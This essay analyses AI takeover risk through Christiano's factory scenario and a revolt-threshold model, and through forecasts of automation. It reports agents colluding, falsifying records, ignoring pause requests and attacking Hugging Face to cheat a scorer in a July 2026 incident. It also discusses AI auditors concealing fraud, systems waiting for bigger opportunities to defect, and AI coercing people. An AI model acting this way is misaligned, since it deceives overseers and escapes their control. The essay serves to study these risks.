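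A February 2026 Anthropic study of its coding agent found that new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They were still paying attention, but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is roughly the difference between the second and third levels of the scale.

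This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because people kept supervising when nobody made them. It also shows how quickly people stop approving each action once they have some trust in a system. Programmers may be unusual, though, because they can test the result and restore an earlier version if the agent breaks something, whereas a nurse can't undo a wrong dose.

### What electric motors suggest

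Factories were slow to adopt electric power even though it was clearly useful. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery at the end of the century. Their share took about twenty more years to reach half.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity mainly because the work had to be redesigned. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved them little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and switch off one without stopping the rest. But the new layout often required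 a new building, and few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still made money.

Electric motors' share of factory power measures work done, so the fairest comparison for AI is the share of work hours that involve it, not the number of firms that use it. By that measure, AI in 2024 was about where electric motors had been in the 1890s. At Anthropic, however, the share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. An AI company is a poor guide to the rest of the economy, as a power company's own workshops would have been in 1900. But factories were slow to rebuild for electricity, which suggests that it made no comparable jump even in favourable places.

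AI should spread faster in office work than motors did in factories, because a firm doesn't need a new building and a supplier can upgrade millions of users overnight. Other differences should slow it down. A factory owner could see at once whether a motor turned the machine, while a hospital may need a long trial to learn whether an AI system's advice is good. AI also faces many more rules than motors did. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious.

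Christiano's point about AI fitting itself to new work matters most here, because the need for redesign slowed the adoption of electricity. If agents can do the redesign, the remaining obstacles are mostly about getting permission. An agent might draw up a new system for an air traffic control centre in an afternoon, but regulators, airlines and controllers would still have to agree to use it.

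## Why would this world put AI systems in a position to take over?

AI systems would be in a position to take over because people would have given them the work that keeps society running and the job of checking each other's work. If nearly all of them turned on humanity at once, people would have few ways to stop them that didn't also rely on AI. It is much less certain that so many systems would ever act together. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on another company without any person telling them to, but they did so to cheat on a test.

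Christiano argues that each step makes the next more likely. Once AI systems work in fields that no person fully understands, people have to judge and train them by results and rely on other AI systems to catch misbehaviour. Power stations, police forces and armies come to run on AI too. By then, anyone who wanted to shut down a dangerous system would need other AI systems to detect the danger, report it honestly and carry out the shutdown.

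### One factory, from design to audit

In 2021 Christiano wrote a story in which all of this happens. Factories appear throughout, and tracing one through the story shows where people lose control.

At first, AI helps engineers design the factory and its robots. The engineers can still tell whether a design is good by reading it, so developers reward the AI for designs the engineers approve of.

Then the designs become too complicated for the engineers to know exactly what the robots are doing or why, or to judge how a design trades quality against cost. They can still see that customers like the product and that shareholders get paid, so developers reward those results instead.

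Soon the factory colludes with the AI auditors that value its output, and an excellent quarterly report turns out to match no actual revenue. People respond sensibly by auditing the auditors, putting cameras in their offices and monitoring their email. When a later check corrects an audit, developers train the systems on the corrected figures and add a large penalty, so the systems learn that a fraud isn't worth committing if it will be discovered a year later.

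By now the factory mostly makes parts for other automated factories. Experts who take it apart find huge numbers of robots and components they don't understand. They can follow a part along the supply chain but can't tell what it is for. They have to ask another AI system whether the factory is making widgets or weapons. Some AI auditors always report that all is well. Others, which developers have trained to be sceptical, always report a problem but can't explain it in terms people understand. After enough of these warnings, people stop paying attention to them.

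In the end, machines disable or corrupt the sensors that people rely on, while reports still show a factory doing well. The machines seize the data centres, replace the training data with data that always shows good results, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

In this scenario, the AI systems keep doing what they learned in training, which was to make sure that nobody reported a problem. People notice the danger while they can still close the new factories, but a country that closed its own alone would fall behind its rivals militarily.

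Christiano wrote that the story made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he didn't offer it as a forecast. A reader asked why an AI inspector wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that people would train systems to explain such risks, so people would have to be unable to see the plot's harm even after someone had pointed out every catch. He counted this demanding condition among the ways the story was more pessimistic than his own expectations. The factories and warehouses described earlier don't come close to meeting it.

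### Dependence that already exists

Audience members at the 2023 talk objected that much of this is already true, since most people don't understand the systems that sustain them. But today some person still understands those systems. For example, an inspector from another organisation can judge a water company's treatment plant even though the company's customers can't. In the factory story, the inspector is another AI system that developers have trained on the same kind of results.

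Besides the power grid, the audience brought up PID controllers, simple devices that hold a temperature, speed or pressure steady. A PID controller adjusts a valve or motor based on how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Industry uses them everywhere, and if they all failed at once, the result could be disastrous.

Christiano didn't find that claim striking. His own claim was only about AI systems built in similar ways, and he expected it to become increasingly plausible that the most sophisticated of these could disempower humanity.

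These examples do show that dependence alone isn't enough for a takeover. A long blackout could kill millions of people, but the broken equipment wouldn't try to stop engineers from repairing it. In a takeover, AI systems would have to keep people from regaining control, and PID controllers can't do that, no matter how many there are.

Soldiers and police are a closer comparison. In most countries they could overthrow the government if they all agreed to, and sometimes they do. People accept this danger because soldiers come from the population they would have to suppress, disagree with each other and can refuse orders. Societies already depend on groups that could seize power, but what usually restrains those groups may not apply to AI.

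### When joining a revolt would pay

Even an AI system that wanted control would have to judge whether an attempt could succeed. Christiano described two situations that could each sustain themselves. In one, people are basically in control, and every system behaves because it expects the others to crush it if it doesn't. In the other, people have lost control, and the systems no longer deter each other because each expects the rest to join a takeover attempt. The systems could have the same goals in both situations and differ only in what they expect each other to do.

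A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose a system gains *V* if it joins a takeover that succeeds and loses *L* if it joins one that fails, compared with carrying on as before. If the chance of success is *p*, joining pays on average when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *V*).

If a failed takeover would be four times as bad for an AI system as a successful one would be good, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 80%. If the two are equal, the chance only has to exceed 50%.

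The chance of success depends on how many others join. The table uses invented numbers for a system that needs a chance above 80%.

| Share of AI systems that join | Chance of success in peacetime | Chance of success in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 70% | 65% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

In peacetime, an AI system will revolt if it expects 90% of the others to join, but not if it expects 10% to. Either expectation comes true if every system shares it. A system that expects 70% to join will revolt during a war but not in peacetime.

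Christiano gave war as an example of a shock that could trigger a takeover, because it makes strange behaviour harder to notice and to deal with. A failure that spreads from system to system could also trigger one. If a few systems misbehave, the world becomes more chaotic, and other systems may conclude that people are losing control and try to seize whatever they can. The flash crash spread in a similar way, as each program's sales set off more sales by others. Systems could also tell each other that it was time to act.

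Every number in the table would rise as AI systems became more capable. As a joint takeover becomes easier, fewer systems have to defect before the rest follow. Broad deployment therefore makes peace less stable, even if no system's goals change.

The calculation leaves out several reasons a system might not join a takeover. A system that doesn't want control gains nothing from success, so it wouldn't join however likely success was. Alignment research aims to produce such systems. A system that still needed people to maintain its machines would gain less from a takeover. And a system that would benefit whether or not it took part might let the others take the risk, which is one reason human revolts often fail to start.

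Small differences between participants can determine whether a revolt spreads. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot unprompted, a second will riot once one other person has, a third once two others have, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, only the first person riots. Unlike the people in either crowd, copies of a single AI model would all need roughly the same chance of success before joining a revolt. Few of them would revolt early and give people a warning, and once the chance was high enough, nearly all of them might join.

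### What punishment teaches

An audience member asked whether AI systems might first take over one country, such as North Korea. Christiano said he would be surprised by anything so dramatic, and that it would depend on the systems' goals. A system whose only goal was to control its own computer for 30 seconds would cause small, local failures. These could be excellent evidence, since people would see the problem while it was still easy to correct.

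The danger comes from training systems not to do it again, which is the obvious response. They may learn that misbehaviour has to be, in his words, "really, truly big", rather than learning to behave. He compared this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and misses the general rule. Developers can punish only the failures they survive and notice, so they might end up with systems that avoid only those failures.

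Selection could have this effect even if no individual system learned anything. Christiano gives the example of a group in which 95% of systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. The 95% tamper with their results at every small opportunity, and developers catch and remove them. The other 5% behave well because they are waiting for a bigger opportunity, so developers keep them.

Developers could reduce this risk by using some failures only as tests and not training on them. If a system behaves well in the kinds of situations where it was never penalised for behaving badly, that is stronger evidence that it can be trusted. But developers would be tempted to train on every serious failure, especially one that had just harmed their customers.

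### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence of how AI agents behave when they can work together comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of their tasks turned out to be impossible. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

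The agents were trying to pass their tests and had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating. But they believed that an automatic scorer would check their methods, and most of them hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

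The agents joined the attack much as Christiano had imagined systems joining a revolt. About 20% of those on the message board were taking part when one of them showed that a serious intrusion was possible. Participation then rose quickly to more than 90%. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. A handful considered alerting people, but none did.

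Agents with little to lose took some of the biggest risks. Other agents recruited them for experiments that might end their runs, choosing those that had nearly used up their computing budget or believed they had already spoiled their own tests. For these agents, *L* in the calculation above was close to zero. The agents also didn't seem to leave the work to others, and many helped with projects that were of no use for their own tasks.

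In other ways the incident was far from a takeover. The agents often got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. They rarely seemed to be hiding from people. They did develop ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records investigators examined contained false entries, but these entries were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer.

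Human defences were slow. Many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped running on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, by which time agents had moved on to OpenAI's own research computers. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how important this was.

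The investigation relied on AI to check AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' work, many millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it read about. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have caught any. Enough people with enough time could still have read the records themselves, but in Christiano's factory no amount of time would have helped.

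OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It locked away the main model involved and expanded its use of AI to monitor what models write as they reason. It also sped up its alignment training, which could teach future agents either not to conspire or to conspire less openly. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning. If it keeps to this, the reasoning should remain a fairly good guide to which lesson the agents have learned.

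At the 2023 talk, Christiano predicted that people wouldn't give up on language models even if one threatened to kill a user's family. OpenAI's response to the attack fits that prediction. When it published its account in August, it was also preparing safeguards for an upcoming model, Astra.

### Would rival companies' systems join in?

About 95% of the agents in the July incident were copies of one research model, and the rest came from the same company. The incident is therefore good evidence that copies of a model can fail together, but it provides little evidence about whether models from competing companies would.

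Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, both in answering questions and in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers later became known. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. Similar designs and similar training on human feedback may contribute, in addition to shared training data.

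But that measure exaggerates the similarity. An unexpected election result makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw in reasoning. The measure also covers mistakes about facts, which are only indirect evidence about goals.

A British test gives more direct evidence of similar misbehaviour. In 10 of 122 runs testing agents' hacking skills, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, and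 it doesn't think anyone came to harm. Models from two rival companies misbehaved in similar ways, but that doesn't mean they would have helped each other.

Several things keep AI systems opposed to each other. They have different owners, who compete and lose money if their systems serve someone else. Each owner will also use AI to watch its own systems. AI systems would need to trust each other to plan a revolt, but people could use the same communication channel to catch them. A security team could pose as an AI system and ask about the plan, so a system that received an invitation to revolt could never be sure that it wasn't a test.

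After one of the agents in July accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages with a code that let others verify the sender. This took them about five days. At least one agent, however, acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents understand messages that seemed to contain too little information, perhaps because copies of a model working on similar tasks have much in common. Models from different companies would lack some of that advantage.

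AI systems that compete with each other can still share an interest. In Christiano's example, two burger chains have marketing systems that compete for customers every day. Both systems might still score better if people had a false picture of what was happening, and each could help bring that about without any agreement between them.

On present evidence, copies of one model are much more likely to fail together than models from different companies. A country would therefore be safer using several companies' models in its army, police and data centres, and safer still if people had checked that those models don't share a motive to misbehave.

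### Losing control without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control even if AI systems never coordinated to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and less obviously because these institutions can't function without people. The economy, for example, depends on people for its workers and most of its customers. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

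If AI did most of the work, this protection would weaken. Governments funded by oil already have less need to please their citizens than governments funded by taxes on wages, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It could also automate its police, so there would be no human officers to refuse an order to break up a protest. Culture would lose a safeguard too. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

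Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of wealth and influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Governments could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. That could prevent poverty, but it would shift the problem from the economy to the state, because people would come to rely on the state for income just as it stopped needing them.

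In this account, the process could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems safe wouldn't be enough to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The comparison with oil also gives some reason for optimism. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for money, although Norway still taxes wages and needs its people to work. Voters would also start with all their current legal powers and could use them early. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion. To help show whether this is happening, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP and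 the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

Gradual disempowerment could also make an AI revolt more likely to succeed. If a government replaced its soldiers and officials with AI, it would lose the people who might have refused to cooperate with a takeover. A misaligned system would then need fewer allies before a takeover was worth attempting.

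## How far away is such a world?

Nobody seems to have forecast Christiano's world as a whole. Forecasters have estimated when some parts of it might arrive, but their dates are far apart, mostly because they are predicting different events. One well-known group expects that by the end of 2027, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Estimates of when AI could survive without any people range from the 2030s to the 2070s, or possibly never. Christiano's world would probably arrive between these two events, with AI taking over software first and office work some years later.

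### From billions of dollars to trillions

Christiano said in 2023 that it wasn't clear how far away such a world was, but that if AI's economic impact doubles once a year, it doesn't take long to go from billions of dollars to trillions. The formula behind this remark is

years = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present size)

Going from $1 billion to $1 trillion takes about ten doublings, or about ten years at Christiano's rate.

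AI companies have already covered most of that distance. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

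Those figures add up to $131 billion, but the two companies count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*), bringing the two companies' total to about $150 billion a year.

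| Revenue doubles every | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion | Years to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.1 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| 2 years | 5.5 | 12.1 | 18.8 |
| Longer and longer (growth slows) | 2.3 | 12 | 22 |

The last row follows a path that Epoch AI's You and Bye suggest in *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). They write that it is natural to expect growth to slow as AI companies approach the size of the world's largest firms, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50%, and then to the 20–30% of mature technology companies. They leave open whether this will happen. The row assumes one year at each of the first three rates and 25% after that.

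A trillion dollars is therefore only a few years away on any of these paths, but the date for $100 trillion, not far below today's world economy, varies by 15 years between them. The starting figure hardly matters, because using $131 billion instead of $150 billion adds only a fifth of a doubling.

The two companies' combined run rate has recently been doubling more slowly. According to You and Bye, it tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026, doubling in under five months. The rise to $131 billion since then implies a doubling time of about nine months. OpenAI's run rate has been flat for two months and is about 20% below what the company expected. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when it had $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third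 quarter*). Anthropic also warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

A few months of slower growth may not mean much, and Anthropic is planning for growth to continue. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its present revenue.

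AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) used the same arithmetic. It started from revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and projected that revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives the method some weight but notes that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

You and Bye suggest judging which row of the table is right by looking at why revenue grows. It grows partly because models improve and partly because more people start using existing models. Growth from new users usually fades after a few years. But if each big improvement attracts its own wave of new users, as coding agents seem to have done from late 2025, revenue can keep growing fast for as long as the improvements continue.

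### Why revenue is a poor measure of control

Suppose a fund pays $50,000 a year for an AI system that decides how to invest $10 billion, and a law firm pays the same amount for chatbots that edit its letters. Both contracts add the same amount to AI revenue, but only the fund has given an AI system any control.

Price changes also make revenue harder to interpret. If competition halves the price of an AI agent, companies can give it twice as much work while revenue stays the same. The work that AI companies give to their own models brings in no revenue, although this is where AI has taken over the most. But some revenue has little to do with AI doing people's jobs. For example, OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly".

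Comparisons with the world economy also mislead. GDP counts the value that each business adds, whereas an AI company's revenue includes money it passes on to chip makers and power companies. Revenue of $100 trillion could hardly fit into an economy of today's size, so either AI makes the economy much larger, or revenue stops growing before it reaches the level in the last column of the table.

Christiano's word was "impact", which could be far larger than revenue if customers get much more value from AI than they pay for it. The doubling argument supports his claim that the distance may be short, but it doesn't show who would be making the decisions by then.

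### What would happen if the people left?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed a more direct test, which is to estimate how much a sector's output would fall if all the people in it stopped work. In a 2026 post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that the drop has always been 100% in every major sector. Farms have far more machinery than they did a thousand years ago, but without people the tractors would stand still and everybody would starve.

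She marks three points on the way from there to full automation:

- **Adequacy:** machines alone can produce something, however slowly and badly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would slow the sector down more than losing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left.

Adequacy concerns only the loss from removing people, and farming shows why. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines, but the machines can't farm alone. The losses from removing people and from removing machines needn't add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. At parity, people would still be better at many important tasks, so removing them would still hurt. Computers have reached supremacy in chess, where a human and a computer playing as a team can draw against a computer only if the human always defers to the machine.

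Cotra applies the test to AI research and AI production, the two fields she expects to set the pace for all the others. She uses "AI production" to mean the whole chain that makes and runs AI systems, including chip factories, the companies that equip them, and power stations.

For AI research, she expected adequacy within a couple of years. She wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that it had already happened, but she guessed that it hadn't. She thought that if teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers, the agents would get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She expected parity perhaps two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year, because at parity the world would in effect have millions of AI researchers instead of thousands of human ones. Together, these estimates put supremacy in AI research at around 2031.

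Nobody is likely to notice when AI reaches adequacy, the point at which it could only just cope with running a company's research. Handing the research over would settle whether AI had reached that point, but no company would do so that early.

In her account, AI production follows from AI research. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories, from far less data than today's systems need. After that, progress would mostly depend on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. By the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and she thinks AI systems could then take over trivially if they wanted to.

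### Self-sufficient AI

In January, Cotra (2026) proposed a related milestone in *Self-sufficient AI*. AI is self-sufficient if AI systems and their machinery could maintain themselves and keep multiplying after every human had died. She proposed this as a clearer target than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in so many ways that they can't agree whether it has arrived.

The requirements for such a world are severe. According to the post, which also appeared in Planned Obsolescence, robots would have to keep the power supply, chips and buildings in repair. To multiply, the AI systems could at first make their software more efficient and run more copies on the same hardware. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They would also need to cope with shortages, their own pollution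 and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Such a world requires AI systems to be widely deployed as well as capable. If people still built and repaired all the power stations, a very capable AI population might not be able to build the robots it needed before the electricity failed. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage of her definition because it brings out a real disagreement about how quickly adoption would follow capability. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were good enough.

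She thought in January that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

Christiano's world would come earlier than this. His AI systems design and run the factories, but his description allows for people who carry parts, climb pylons and replace motors. If everyone died, that world's economy would probably stop.

AI systems could even come to run some sectors before they reach adequacy, because people can lose control of a business long before it can operate without them. Imagine a warehouse in which an AI system makes every decision and people with headsets do all the lifting. Without the people, output would fall to zero, so the warehouse would have made no progress on Cotra's test, even though the AI system was running it. Her milestones measure whether people are still needed, while Christiano's scenario depends on whether they are still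 in charge.

### Ten years or fifty?

In June 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Cotra repeats her forecast that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

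Cotra and Lee disagree first about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is the robots' brains, which AI companies are good at improving. She thinks brains were also the main problem with self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are far from good enough too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up a delicate object takes exactly the right force, and a human hand has a great many touch sensors and ways to move. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned that robot hands might compensate by using kinds of sensor that people don't have, just as self-driving cars add radar and lidar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

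Lee gives at least as much weight to repair. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger. He compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in several ways, but nobody knows how to make one that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch.

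Even after the first robot can do everything a person can, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are the hundred million or billion cheap, reliable ones that would replace people. He bases this partly on Starship, whose simple delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he visited one site six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

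Cotra asked whether a clear trend in production, once it began, would be worth extrapolating. She understood that manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. As a rough illustration, if they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. That is in the range of the "millions of bodies" she thinks an AI civilisation would need, but only a tenth of Lee's lower figure. Reaching that figure would take a little over 13 years.

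The same calculation shows why repair matters. If every robot lasts at least ten years, all 10 million are working at the end. If each one lasts a year, about 5 million are working. But if each wears out after a week and nobody can repair it cheaply, only about 100,000 are working at any one time.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about how much of an obstacle tacit knowledge is. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because there is money in it, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error.

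Lee wasn't sure that replacing a chip factory's staff would be hugely profitable. It would save their wages, but the profits would be huge only if the staff were what limited production. Cotra replied that TSMC, the industry's largest manufacturer, is already struggling to meet demand from AI companies, so anything that helped it build factories faster would be worth a great deal.

The last 1% of each task may be the hardest to automate. Lee expects companies to buy a cheap specialised robot that does 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as setting down a box of parts. Those leftover jobs are scattered around the world, so if the AI industry needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra thinks it plausible that a civilisation of AI systems and millions of robots would need only thousands of people for such work. Lee guesses at least millions, and perhaps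 hundreds of millions.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee didn't object. She would like somebody to map the whole production chain and track how the number of people needed changes. If it fell to a few thousand, AI systems might be able to keep themselves running by bribing or coercing enough people.

She also sees a route that avoids most of Lee's objections. Superintelligent systems might direct laboratory work that produced tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and so never need humanoid robots. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some technology like this, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

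Lee's examples are good evidence about machines that companies introduced with human engineers, but weaker evidence about machines designed by the far more capable AI that Cotra's forecast assumes. Still, the striking advances since June have been in mathematics and software. They support Cotra's view that AI's cognitive abilities will improve quickly, but do not affect Lee's points about hands, repairs and distant mines.

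The two agree on a point that matters more for Christiano's scenario, which is that AI could in theory run a whole society well before robots can fully replace people. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more earlier, with an AI model making all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces following its instructions. He doesn't think people would put up with that, and he hopes they wouldn't.

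### Forecasts of different events

Most published forecasts cover what AI will be able to do rather than what people will let it do. The table sorts the main forecasts by the event they predict.

| Event | Kind of event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company would sooner lose its human researchers than its AI | Research automation | Likely in 2027 (AI Futures Project) |
| AI can do all white-collar work | Task ability | 35–65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project) |
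| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Task ability | 50% by 2047 (AI researchers surveyed in 2023) |
| Full automation | Ability and deployment | Median 2040 (Erdil) |
| AI could survive without people | Ability and deployment | More likely than not by 2036 (Cotra); median about 2076 (Lee) |

The first two come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research speeds itself up beyond human control. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to Cotra's parity but stricter, because it compares the AI with the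 best researchers anywhere rather than the company's current staff.

The evidence that moved them most was METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives more detail. METR used a score that combines many tests, most with clear goals and checkable answers. The models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

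METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgment gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and researchers' own reports of how much faster AI makes them, extended the same way, gave mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

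The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from one company over about a year, and several rely on METR's estimate, the low end of which would mean almost no speed-up. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote quickly and couldn't reach strong conclusions about why their earlier model had been wrong. They could also be right about AI research but expect white-collar work to be automated too soon, since research at an AI company is unusually easy to automate.

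Their dates have moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member. His median for AI that outperforms top experts was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 in December 2022. By the end of 2025, he didn't expect even automated coding, an easier milestone, until late 2029. He moved that date to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should change their minds with the evidence, but a date that has moved by years in both directions could easily move again.

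Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who took part in a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, expects a longer wait. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. Christiano's world requires less than full automation, so it could come well before 2040 on Erdil's view too.

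Larger panels have given later dates, though most of those forecasts are old. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey in which 1,714 AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. It also reports that 43 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 12% chance of human-level AI by 2043, and that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "general AI" in July 2033. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks between 2022 and 2025, which is a reason for some caution about their later dates.

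Forecasts in the 2023 survey depended heavily on wording. The date for a 50% chance of full automation was 2047 when the question was about every *task*, but 2116 when it was about every *occupation*. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents either hadn't thought it through or believed that a job involves much more than its tasks.

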